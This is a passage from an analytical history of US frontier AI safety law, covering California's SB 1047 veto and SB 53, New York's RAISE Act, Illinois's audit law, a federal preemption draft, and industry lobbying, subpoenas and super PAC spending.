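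Supporters could say that this difference is real and that a law about catastrophes should reflect it. The bill also required only reasonable precautions, not a guarantee. But even after the amendments, the open-source community had reason to fear the bill, because a cautious company might well have stopped publishing its largest models.

The trade associations said that developers would face harsh penalties, perhaps even criminal ones, for failing to foresee how other people would use their models. The Assembly committee answered that the bill covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, and banned their release only in extreme cases. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz summarized most of the bill's duties as having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. Both descriptions are partly accurate. The everyday duties were light, but a company that misjudged what counted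 as "reasonable" could lose tens of millions of dollars, and in April even the Senate's analysts were uneasy about how often the word appeared.

### Whose interests the bill served

Many opponents called the bill a plot by the big AI companies to shut out competitors, and critics had made a similar accusation about licensing in 2023. This time, with a bill close to passing, the companies had to take sides. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI supported it. The accusation is therefore wrong about three of the largest companies. It is weaker but still possible for Anthropic and xAI, which might have expected the rules to hurt their rivals more.

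In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, 2024), Wiener said that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". He often pointed out that the companies had already promised to do much of what the bill required. But a company can sincerely intend to test its models and still not want the attorney general to judge whether it tested them well enough.

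Critics also questioned Hendrycks's motives. He held a stake in a startup that tests AI models for safety, and a law requiring such tests might have brought it business. Hendrycks gave up the stake, which Astral Codex Ten values at about $20 million. That removed the financial conflict, although he also advised xAI, one of the companies the bill would have covered.

The bill's opponents also had interests at stake. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, wrote in Fortune that the shutdown requirement would badly damage open-source AI, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, cited Li when opposing the bill. An article quoted by Astral Codex Ten pointed out that neither mentioned Li had founded a billion-dollar start-up with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that ran the loudest campaign against SB 1047.

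The Senate analysis described the bill's backers as "a host of tech companies and labor organizations", but its list contained only one labour organisation, a council of iron workers. Most of the others were start-ups, investors and AI safety groups, including student clubs at Harvard and MIT. By June, a larger union, SEIU California, had joined, and the number of registered opponents had grown from nine to 19. The new opponents included an association for companies that supply road barriers.

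### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. After the summer's amendments, the Assembly approved it by 49 to 15 and the Senate accepted the final text by 29 to 9, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The companies had won several concessions by then, but eight more senators voted no than in May. The public campaign evidently created more opponents than the amendments won over.

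Public opinion seems to have favoured the bill. After opponents published a poll with a loaded question, supporters published one whose wording people on both sides had agreed on, and it found Californians backing the bill by 62 percent to 25. Most respondents probably knew little about the bill, so the poll is better evidence that they wanted AI rules in general than that they supported this particular bill.

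Newsom waited almost until his deadline. Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) begins by noting that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before it acted, but gave three main reasons for rejecting the bill:

1. It covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security".
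2. It ignored how people used a model. A large system would face strict standards even for basic functions, whether or not anyone used it for critical decisions or with sensitive data, as The Decoder's *Newsom rejects California's AI bill, says it gives false sense of security* quotes him.
3. Regulation should rest on empirical evidence about what AI systems can do.

Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone sincerely objected to the bill for leaving out small models, since opponents had spent months demanding protection for small developers. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had raised that objection in its April letter, but as a reason to drop the bill. The coalition never proposed covering small models, and Newsom offered no stricter bill either. The objection is correct, though an incomplete law can still be better than none.

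His second reason fits some dangers much better than others. It makes sense to regulate a bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan. But if a terrorist adapts a published model to design a weapon, a rule about proper uses won't help, because the terrorist will ignore it. The developer is the last person in that chain who is likely to obey the law. Newsom's criteria mostly describe cases like the bank's, whereas SB 1047 dealt with dangers like the weapon.

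In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He also said he would have welcomed the governor's comments while there was still time to amend the text.

Supporters suspected that Newsom vetoed the bill to return a favour to Ron Conway, a technology investor and old ally who had given $200,000 to help him survive a 2021 recall election and reportedly lobbied against SB 1047. Astral Codex Ten shares this suspicion but admits that it doesn't fully understand why Conway cared about the bill, and nobody has produced evidence that Newsom was returning a favour. Even without a donor's call, Newsom had reason to avoid upsetting the leading AI companies, because most of them are in California.

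Newsom supported other AI regulation despite vetoing SB 1047. He had signed 17 other AI bills in the month before the veto, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024). On the day of the veto, he also announced a group of experts, including Li, to advise the state on rules for frontier models. Wiener said he would work with them on a new bill the following year.

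## From the veto to the laws of California and New York

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care against a catastrophe. Senator Wiener and his allies then sought a different requirement in his next bill, SB 53, which lets developers choose their own precautions but requires them to publish and follow them. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. New York and Illinois have since adopted laws with largely the same wording.

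The two approaches differ most when a company's tests reveal a serious danger. If a company found that its new model gave a novice real help with a biological weapon and released it anyway, California's attorney general could have sued under SB 1047 on the ground that the release posed an unreasonable risk. Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue only if the company broke its own published rules, misled the public or failed to file a report.

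### The governor's expert report

Newsom's expert group published its final report on 17 June 2025. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

The Assembly's privacy committee quoted the report at length when it analysed SB 53. The experts argued that AI companies know far more about their models' dangers than anyone else does, and compared them with tobacco companies, which concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. They wanted developers to explain the risks they had found and what they had done about them. They also recommended compulsory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users.

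The experts pointed out that most existing whistleblower protections cover only employees who report something illegal. A company that releases a model without following its own safety policy may not have broken any law, so an engineer who reports it may not be protected.

The experts were more cautious about whom to regulate. They thought basing regulation on company size was generally a mistake, because a small company such as China's DeepSeek can build an influential and potentially risky model. They also wanted officials to be able to change both the thresholds and what the thresholds measure.

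The report was politically useful to Wiener because it would have made a second veto hard to explain. Newsom had asked for evidence-based rules in his veto message, and his own experts had now described what such rules might contain. But the main idea was older than the report. Wiener had already proposed this kind of disclosure in his intent bill of September 2023, and he returned to roughly that approach after a year spent on shutdown switches and liability.

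### How SB 53 grew

SB 53 began as a much smaller bill that protected whistleblowers and revived CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The Senate passed that version by 37 votes to none.

Two of SB 53's three outside sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, had also sponsored SB 1047. The third, the Secure AI Project, is an advocacy group that works on state legislation. It replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which isn't even on the Assembly's list of the bill's supporters. The organisers of the 2023 statement on extinction were therefore no longer at the front of the campaign, though it is unclear whether anyone planned this. The coalition had also broadened to include the state's labour federation, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and the University of California, which stood to host CalCompute.

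On 9 July, three weeks after the experts reported, Wiener added disclosure duties for the largest developers to his bill. The US Senate had just dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, so the states were free to act. Encode AI (2025) wrote in its announcement that the bill "codifies voluntary commitments" by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Unusually for an advocacy group, Encode emphasised how little the bill would change for companies that had kept those commitments, presumably because opponents had portrayed SB 1047 as a threat to the whole industry.

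A week later, the Assembly's privacy committee strengthened the bill. Its amendments would require developers to state which abilities they considered dangerous and disclose when a model had them. Developers would also have to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, although the bill didn't require them to have that ability. The committee added yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. To spare start-ups, it limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue.

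### The September amendments

Wiener narrowed the bill again in early September. The committee's staff had called the July version "light-touch" and now called it "very light-touch". Their analysis lists more than a dozen changes, including these:

- The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation.
- Developers no longer had to publish assessments of the risks from models they use inside the company. Instead they send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must keep them confidential.
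- Contractors lost whistleblower protection. They include the outside testers whom companies hire to look for dangers.
- The audits due from 2030 disappeared.
- The revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- The attorney general lost the power to update the definition of a covered developer. The Department of Technology may only recommend changes to the Legislature.

Two changes to the definitions may matter as much. The July text would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights. The final text requires a report only if someone dies or is injured as a result, so theft by a spy who never uses the model openly may go unreported. The July text also treated the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" as dangerous. The final text covers cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, which seems to exclude a model that helps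 a human hacker cut off a city's power.

One change made the law broader. The July version of the bill defined a catastrophe as more than 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The final text lowered the casualty threshold to 50.

The staff wrote that the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns" but didn't say who had asked for which. The best clue is a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, thanked Wiener for the recent improvements and asked for more. They still thought a $1 million penalty was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and wanted 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. They also objected to whistleblower rules for a single industry and worried that confidential reports would leak. These groups therefore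 probably pressed for the lower penalty, the confidential summaries and the narrower whistleblower clause.

They probably did not ask for the higher revenue threshold. Their letter criticised the $500 million figure and quoted the governor's experts on DeepSeek. Mid-sized AI companies had more to gain from the higher threshold, but nobody has publicly taken credit for it.

Anthropic, which supported the bill, preferred its disclosure rules to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. The governor's office also had an obvious interest in the final wording, but the Assembly's analysis doesn't mention any request from it. Wiener said the bill carried out the experts' recommendations, yet by September it no longer included the independent checks they favoured, and it relied on company revenue, which they had warned against.

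### What California's law requires

SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. All of them must publish a short report when they release such a model, with basic facts such as its intended uses and the languages it supports. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger.

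Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including how they define dangerous abilities, protect model weights and manage risks from models used internally. They must summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model.

The most important words in the law are probably "implement" and "comply with", because they require a large developer to follow its framework as well as publish it. The attorney general can sue if it doesn't. This goes beyond ordinary disclosure by turning a voluntary promise into a legal duty.

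But the company can change the promise. Suppose it has promised not to release any model that passes a certain test for dangerous biology, and its new model passes. The law wouldn't stop the company from rewriting that rule and releasing the model, as long as it published the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. A company that promises little is also harder to sue than one that promises a lot, so the law may reward vague frameworks.

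CalCompute survived, but only as a requirement that a 14-member consortium produce a plan for it by January 2027. The requirement applies only if the Legislature provides money.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, on 12 June 2025, five days before California's experts reported. The bill, by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, stayed much closer to SB 1047. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, the version the legislature passed barred developers from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" and required them to report safety incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred.

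It is hard to establish who advised Bores and Gounardes, because New York lacks California's custom of naming a bill's outside sponsors in committee analyses. The bill's text is better evidence of its origins. SB 1047 had a similar ban, the same 72-hour deadline and the same term, "critical harm". The penalties also match, though less obviously. For the cheapest model that SB 1047 covered, at $100 million, its maximum fines of 10 and then 30 percent come to $10 million and $30 million, which are exactly the maximum penalties in the RAISE Act. Whoever wrote the New York bill almost certainly had a copy of SB 1047, but the text was publicly available.

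An earlier version of the bill protected employees and contractors who reported dangers, with a $10,000 penalty for each violation. Gluck found no whistleblower protection in the version that passed and went to Governor Kathy Hochul.

Hochul waited six months, during which Newsom signed SB 53. She then signed the RAISE Act on 19 December, on condition that the legislature amend it. Legislators introduced the amendment in January 2026 and it became law in March, Botero and Zweifel-Keegan write in *The new frontier*. They call the result a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states follow California's rules.

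The amendment replaced most of the bill with California's text. Gluck updated the comparison after Hochul signed and found that the two laws define catastrophic risk identically. The main difference in the section on safety frameworks is that California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe how it "handles" each one. New York's wording might suggest slightly more concern with what the company actually does.

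New York added some provisions of its own. A large developer may not build or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a statement of its ownership and contacts with the Department of Financial Services. The developer only has to file this information and pay a share of the programme's costs, though the requirement somewhat resembles a licence. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The department can also write rules, including new reporting requirements, whereas California's Department of Technology can only make recommendations.

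The table uses Gluck's two comparisons and the Assembly committee's summary of SB 1047. "Outcome" refers to the two laws as they now stand.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | 10^26; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | 10^26 and $100 million in computing cost | As SB 53 | Survived |
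| Safety plan | Needed before training, with reasonable precautions | Company sets its own standard, publishes it and must follow it | Needed before release, with appropriate safeguards | As SB 53 | Weakened |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | Yes | No | Vanished |
| Outside audits | Every year | No | No | No | Vanished |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Weakened in California, survived in New York |
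| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Only for employees who work on safety risks | No | No | Weakened in California, vanished in New York |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Weakened |

The requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, which was so contentious in 2024, appears in none of the three later texts. The penalties shrank the most. For a model that cost $1 billion in computing, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of $100 million for a first violation, a hundred times the maximum in either law.

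### Illinois brings back audits

Illinois became the third state to adopt the California text when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that Scott Wisor, the Secure AI Project's policy director, helped shape the bill. The Secure AI Project was also an outside sponsor of California's SB 53, and its influence on the Illinois bill is better documented than any such influence in New York.

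The Illinois law keeps California's threshold and definitions but requires a yearly independent audit of whether a large developer is following its framework. It also strengthens whistleblower protection. Companies must give their directors and senior officers a summary of internal safety complaints every quarter. The act takes effect in January 2027, but the audits and frameworks are not due until 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

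The bill passed the Illinois House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. Anthropic supported it, as did OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047. TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without any national standard. This is a reasonable worry about a new profession, but it applies less to an audit that only checks whether a company follows its own written rules.

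OpenAI had told an Illinois Senate committee in April that it still preferred federal rules, but that Illinois, California and New York could together set a "de facto national direction". Lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 20 percent of the country's people and 40 percent of its AI market. Few companies would build a separate model for the rest of the country, so the strictest of the three laws may in practice apply everywhere. Companies that already had to comply with California's law also gave up less by accepting similar rules in a third state.

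Wisor told Dougherty that he still wanted outsiders to judge how dangerous a model is and whether it is ready for release. An auditor, he said, can confirm that a company did everything in its framework, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world."

### The federal draft and its preemption clause

Representatives Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, released their draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026 to collect comments before introducing a bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026).

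The draft would create federal duties for large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In exchange, it would bar states for three years from writing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Overriding state law with federal law in this way is called preemption. The clause would most clearly apply to the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. A state law about the use of AI, for example in hiring, seems safer, although companies would probably argue in court about where development ends and use begins.

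Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Preemption would especially hurt advocates who have relied on the states. Each new state law has given them another chance to recover something they lost in the last one, and the federal plan would suspend that process for three years.

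The argument for the trade is that Congress could require more than any state has. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which grew out of the draft in July, repeats SB 53's definitions almost word for word. It also includes New York's registration requirement and 72-hour deadline, along with yearly audits like those in Illinois.

The bill would reverse several parts of the September 2025 amendments. Developers would have to report any theft of model weights, even if no one was hurt. The definition of catastrophic risk would include help with a "cyber" weapon. The maximum penalty would still be $1 million, but each day would count as a separate violation, so a company that published its framework 100 days late could owe up to $100 million.

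The bill also answers Wisor's complaint, at least for the biggest companies. For developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, the bill's licensed verifiers would judge whether the safety measures were good enough, not just whether the company had followed them. The measures would be good enough if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. That standard is vague enough that two competent verifiers could easily disagree about it, but none of the three state laws has a standard of this kind.

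Under one clause, the Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so dangerous models could fall below the threshold as training becomes more efficient. SB 53 lets the Department of Technology recommend a change in either direction.

Under the FRONTIER Act, companies would not have to publish frameworks until at least a year after the bill became law. If Congress combined that timetable with an immediate ban on enforcing state laws, companies could spend a year with no legal duty to have a framework.

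The state laws allow federal rules to substitute for their own in some cases. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict. Illinois will do so only if the federal rule also requires audits as rigorous as the state's.

Obernolte's supporters describe the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, in a summary quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In September it was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Even committee approval would not have guaranteed a floor vote. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer and that none had reached the floor by the middle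 of September. Unless the House and Senate both pass the bill before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### What the laws added to existing practice

Some people see these laws as a successful compromise in which advocates gave up the ban on risky releases and got the safety framework into law. Others think the companies conceded almost nothing, because they were publishing frameworks before any state required it.

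The sceptics can quote SB 53's own supporters. Encode advertised the bill as a way to codify existing commitments. Anthropic's letter to the Assembly said the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other AI companies already followed, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar approaches. The law sets no minimum standard for a framework. The maximum penalty is 0.002 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, although the embarrassment of being sued might do more harm.

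The best reply, also in Anthropic's letter, is that as models get more powerful, a company that spends time and money on safety may lose ground to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to cut back on safety when its rivals do. A law that requires today's practices can therefore be worth having even if it changes nothing on the day it takes effect. This argument depends on the law stopping companies from cutting back, which SB 53 does only partly, because a company can weaken its framework as long as it publicly explains why. Having to explain will do more to deter a company that cares about its reputation than one that is desperate to catch up.

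Some of the duties were also new. In its letter, Anthropic described published policies and detailed reports on each model as existing practice. It did not say that companies were already sending the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, or that they were already required to report serious incidents to anyone within 15 days. Those summaries may be the most valuable part of the law, since they can warn officials about a model that the public doesn't know exists.

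It is too early to judge the laws by their results. In late 2026 only California's was in force, and its first official reports, with anonymous totals of safety incidents and whistleblower complaints, are due in January 2027. The underlying reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders won't be able to tell which company had an incident, or whether a low total means little went wrong or companies reported little. The published frameworks are easier to check, because a researcher could compare each company's version from before SB 53 with the current one and count how many specific promises the company added, dropped or made vaguer.

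For now, the sceptics are mostly right about what California's law demanded of the leading companies when Newsom signed it. They are less convincing about where state law is heading. Wiener dropped the audit requirement from his bill in September 2025 to satisfy its opponents, and ten months later Illinois enacted one with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. But no state has enacted SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, the part of that bill that could have stopped a company from doing something it wanted to do.

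## How industry answered in lobbying, courts and elections

From 2023 on, many of the largest AI companies and their investors worked against the rules that safety groups wanted. They began with ordinary lobbying, but by 2025 OpenAI was sending subpoenas to nonprofits, the industry's allies in Washington were trying to override state laws, and investors had set up a fund to defeat candidates who wanted regulation. The industry was not united, however, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois audit law of 2026.

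### Lobbying money on each side

*Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?* (Henshall, 2024) reports that Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft each spent more than $10 million on federal lobbying in 2023, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which later sponsored SB 1047, spent $80,000. Together, the four companies spent at least 500 times as much as the fund. That ratio overstates the gap in spending on AI, because much of the companies' lobbying concerned other subjects, though nobody outside the companies knows how much.

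Microsoft's lobbying spending had fallen to $9.4 million by 2025, when Amazon spent $17.9 million and Alphabet $13.1 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Meta spent nearly $6 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to the political reform group Issue One (2026). Spending grew much faster at companies that had spent little before. Nvidia spent $4.9 million in 2025, seven times as much as in 2024. Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million in the second quarter of 2026, also according to Issue One. Anthropic had spent only $210,000 in all of 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026).

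POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) puts combined lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at $7.5 million in the third quarter, up 23 percent from the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies total $4.4 million. POGO may have added outside lobbying firms' reports to the companies' own, which would count some money twice. Both sets of figures show spending rising.

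Safety nonprofits continued to spend very little on lobbying. The Center for AI Policy reported spending $77,591 in the first quarter of 2025, its last full quarter before it ran short of money, according to Legis1.

In *Generative Influence*, a study for the watchdog Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) found that 3,570 people lobbied on AI at least once in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. If each lobbyist is counted once per client, corporations and their trade groups hired 5,016 and everyone else hired 1,094. That ratio of less than five to one doesn't compare industry with AI safety groups, because the corporate figure includes hospitals and retailers that merely use AI, and the other figure includes unions and universities.

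Anthropic is hard to classify in any such comparison. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that its lobbyists worked on AI safety standards and export controls in 2026. The company has supported several of the state laws. It also belongs to the Data Center Coalition, a trade group that lobbied the White House on data centres.

### What the totals leave out

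Lobbying disclosures omit most of what safety donors paid for, because fellowships and research grants don't count as lobbying. A Horizon fellow costs about $150,000 a year, nearly twice what the Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent on lobbying in all of 2023.

The totals also probably understate what companies spend to influence lawmakers, because they cover only conversations about specific laws, Hamza Chaudhry, a policy specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told Henshall. Much of the work is more general. Craig Albright, the chief lobbyist of a software trade group, said in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* that members of Congress "want to be educated" about AI, and that educating them is the main thing the group does. Varun Krovi of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund described the same method, and said it builds trust because the lobbyist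 isn't asking anyone to support or oppose a bill.

Access may also matter more than money. Top White House officials and senior Republican aides who are considering a move on AI regularly make their first outside call to Andreessen Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026). These calls cost the firm almost nothing and give it a chance to object before anyone has drafted a bill.

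The fairest way to compare spending is one kind at a time. The election figures come from *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

| Kind of spending | Companies and investors | AI safety donors and groups |
|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying in 2023, all subjects | Over $10 million each for four companies | $80,000 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund |
| Fellowships | About 35 percent of the funding for six AAAS fellows in the Senate | About $15 million for Horizon's fellowship by October 2023 |
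| Think tanks | No comparable total | Over $90 million to CSET in 2019–21; $39.3 million to RAND in 2023–24 |
| Election spending to June 2026 | $22 million | Nearly $28 million, much of it from groups that Anthropic supports |

Industry was far ahead in lobbying, and safety donors were probably far ahead in fellowships, so each side could honestly call itself the underdog by citing the row where it trailed. The think tank row is the least certain, because technology companies also fund policy research and CSET works on many subjects besides catastrophic risk.

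### The 2024 campaign in Washington

In the spring of 2024, Politico described a loose industry campaign against strict rules for frontier models. IBM and Meta led it, joined by Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, smaller AI companies and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that AI was more a business opportunity than an existential danger, and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

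The participants had different reasons to worry about licensing. IBM and Meta published models for anyone to download, a practice that a licensing system might have stopped. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that would have needed licences, and Nvidia sells chips used to run AI models.

Several lawmakers' stated views shifted around this time:

- **Representative Ted Lieu**, a California Democrat, had declared himself "freaked out" by frontier models in 2023 and called for regulation. By 2024 he wanted someone to identify the specific threat before he would legislate.
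- **Representative Jay Obernolte**, who chaired the House's AI task force, had spent months in conversation with IBM and its allies. He called licences "the wrong path" and said that his colleagues had become more realistic about AI's dangers, which did not include "an army of evil robots".
- **Senator Todd Young** said that the more people learned about the models, the more comfortable they were with the steps government had already taken.

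It is hard to tell how much of this the campaign caused. Obernolte has a graduate degree in AI and was never an obvious supporter of licensing, so the lobbyists may simply have been helping an ally, as Hall and Deardorff's theory predicts. They are more likely to have persuaded Lieu, but his question was a fair one, and he might have asked it without hearing from IBM. Young was not alarmed about AI, even though he had hosted one of the outside-funded fellows Politico wrote about in 2023.

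The change was also narrower than it looked. Two years later, Obernolte helped introduce a federal bill on catastrophic risk that would license the outside verifiers who check AI companies, but not the companies themselves. The 2024 campaign probably helped end support in Congress for licensing developers, but support for disclosure and audits continued.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, the Midas Project and several other nonprofits that had criticised it. It issued the subpoenas in its litigation with Elon Musk, a co-founder who had sued to stop the company's change from nonprofit control to a more conventional structure.

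Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, made the matter public that October, after Governor Newsom had signed SB 53. He said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home one evening in August to deliver a subpoena for his private communications about the bill, which Encode was sponsoring and the legislature was still debating. He accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics, and said that Musk neither funded Encode nor had any part in the bill.

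Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had itself entered the dispute by filing a brief supporting Musk's position. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding groups that took Musk's side, and Kwon called such subpoenas a normal part of litigation. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the episode "doesn't seem great".

Kwon's answer justifies some of the questions, since a company may reasonably ask whether its opponent in court is secretly funding a group that files a brief supporting him. But his answer doesn't explain why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about a California bill, particularly one that would also regulate Musk's AI company.

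Calvin refused to hand over the documents, and he said OpenAI did not pursue the matter. The subpoena did not stop Encode's campaign, and SB 53 became law. But even an unsuccessful subpoena can do serious harm to a small group. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said insurers had declined to cover the group because of the dispute.

### Attempts to override state laws

Industry's allies in Washington also tried to block state AI laws as a whole. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them, as part of President Trump's main tax and spending bill. Senator Cruz rewrote the provision for the Senate so that states that regulated AI would risk losing federal broadband money. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

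AI safety groups and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ban, but they probably weren't decisive. Because the ban covered every kind of state AI law, it also drew opposition from people who had little interest in frontier models. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had objected, and the compromise that might have saved the ban collapsed when Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee withdrew her support. She worried that it would block laws that protect children online and musicians whose voices AI can copy.

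That September, Cruz said the idea was "not at all dead". Republican leaders tried and failed to add a version to the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump acted without Congress by signing an executive order. He directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them.

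An executive order can't cancel a state law, and this one did not noticeably slow the states with frontier AI laws. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois enacted its law the following July. The White House may have had more influence over Republican states. It pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Fiefia publicly defied the administration, campaigned against AI companies' political money and won his race for the state Senate.

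### Leading the Future and Public First

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest super PAC focused on AI, started in August 2025 with around $100 million to promote light regulation and one national rulebook in place of state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*).

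Leading the Future took its methods from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC spent heavily in 2024 to punish hostile candidates and reward friendly ones. Josh Vlasto, one of the two people who run Leading the Future, also speaks for the crypto super PAC, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*.

This kind of spending fits the theory of lobbying as exchange much better than fellowships or model bills do. One objection to that theory was that neither side can enforce a deal. A super PAC can partly overcome this because legislators may change their behaviour to avoid becoming its next target. Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that both AI networks were partly "sending a signal to other politicians".

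The safety side's main network, Public First, started a few months later. Its central action fund, Public First Action, said by the end of June 2026 that it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Three affiliated super PACs support Democrats, Republicans or both. Anthropic has given the action fund $40 million in two equal gifts (Earle, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, 2026), and Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

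*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its donation to Public First Action could not pay for elections. The donation could still free other money for that purpose. If the group had planned to spend $20 million from other donors on public education, it could use Anthropic's gift for that and move the other $20 million to election work.

Neither network is very open about its money. Public First Action doesn't publish a list of its donors. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's findings. A watchdog says this breaks federal disclosure rules. Critics of Open Philanthropy had complained about hidden influence in 2023, but the foundation at least published its grants.

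### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly author, was running for Congress in a safe Democratic district in Manhattan, where the June 2026 primary would decide the race. The super PAC's leaders accused him of writing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would hold back the whole country. The group's first advertisements ran shortly before news broke that Hochul might weaken the RAISE Act. Nobody has shown that the advertisements affected the governor's decision, though the timing invites suspicion. California's milder law had already given her a model.

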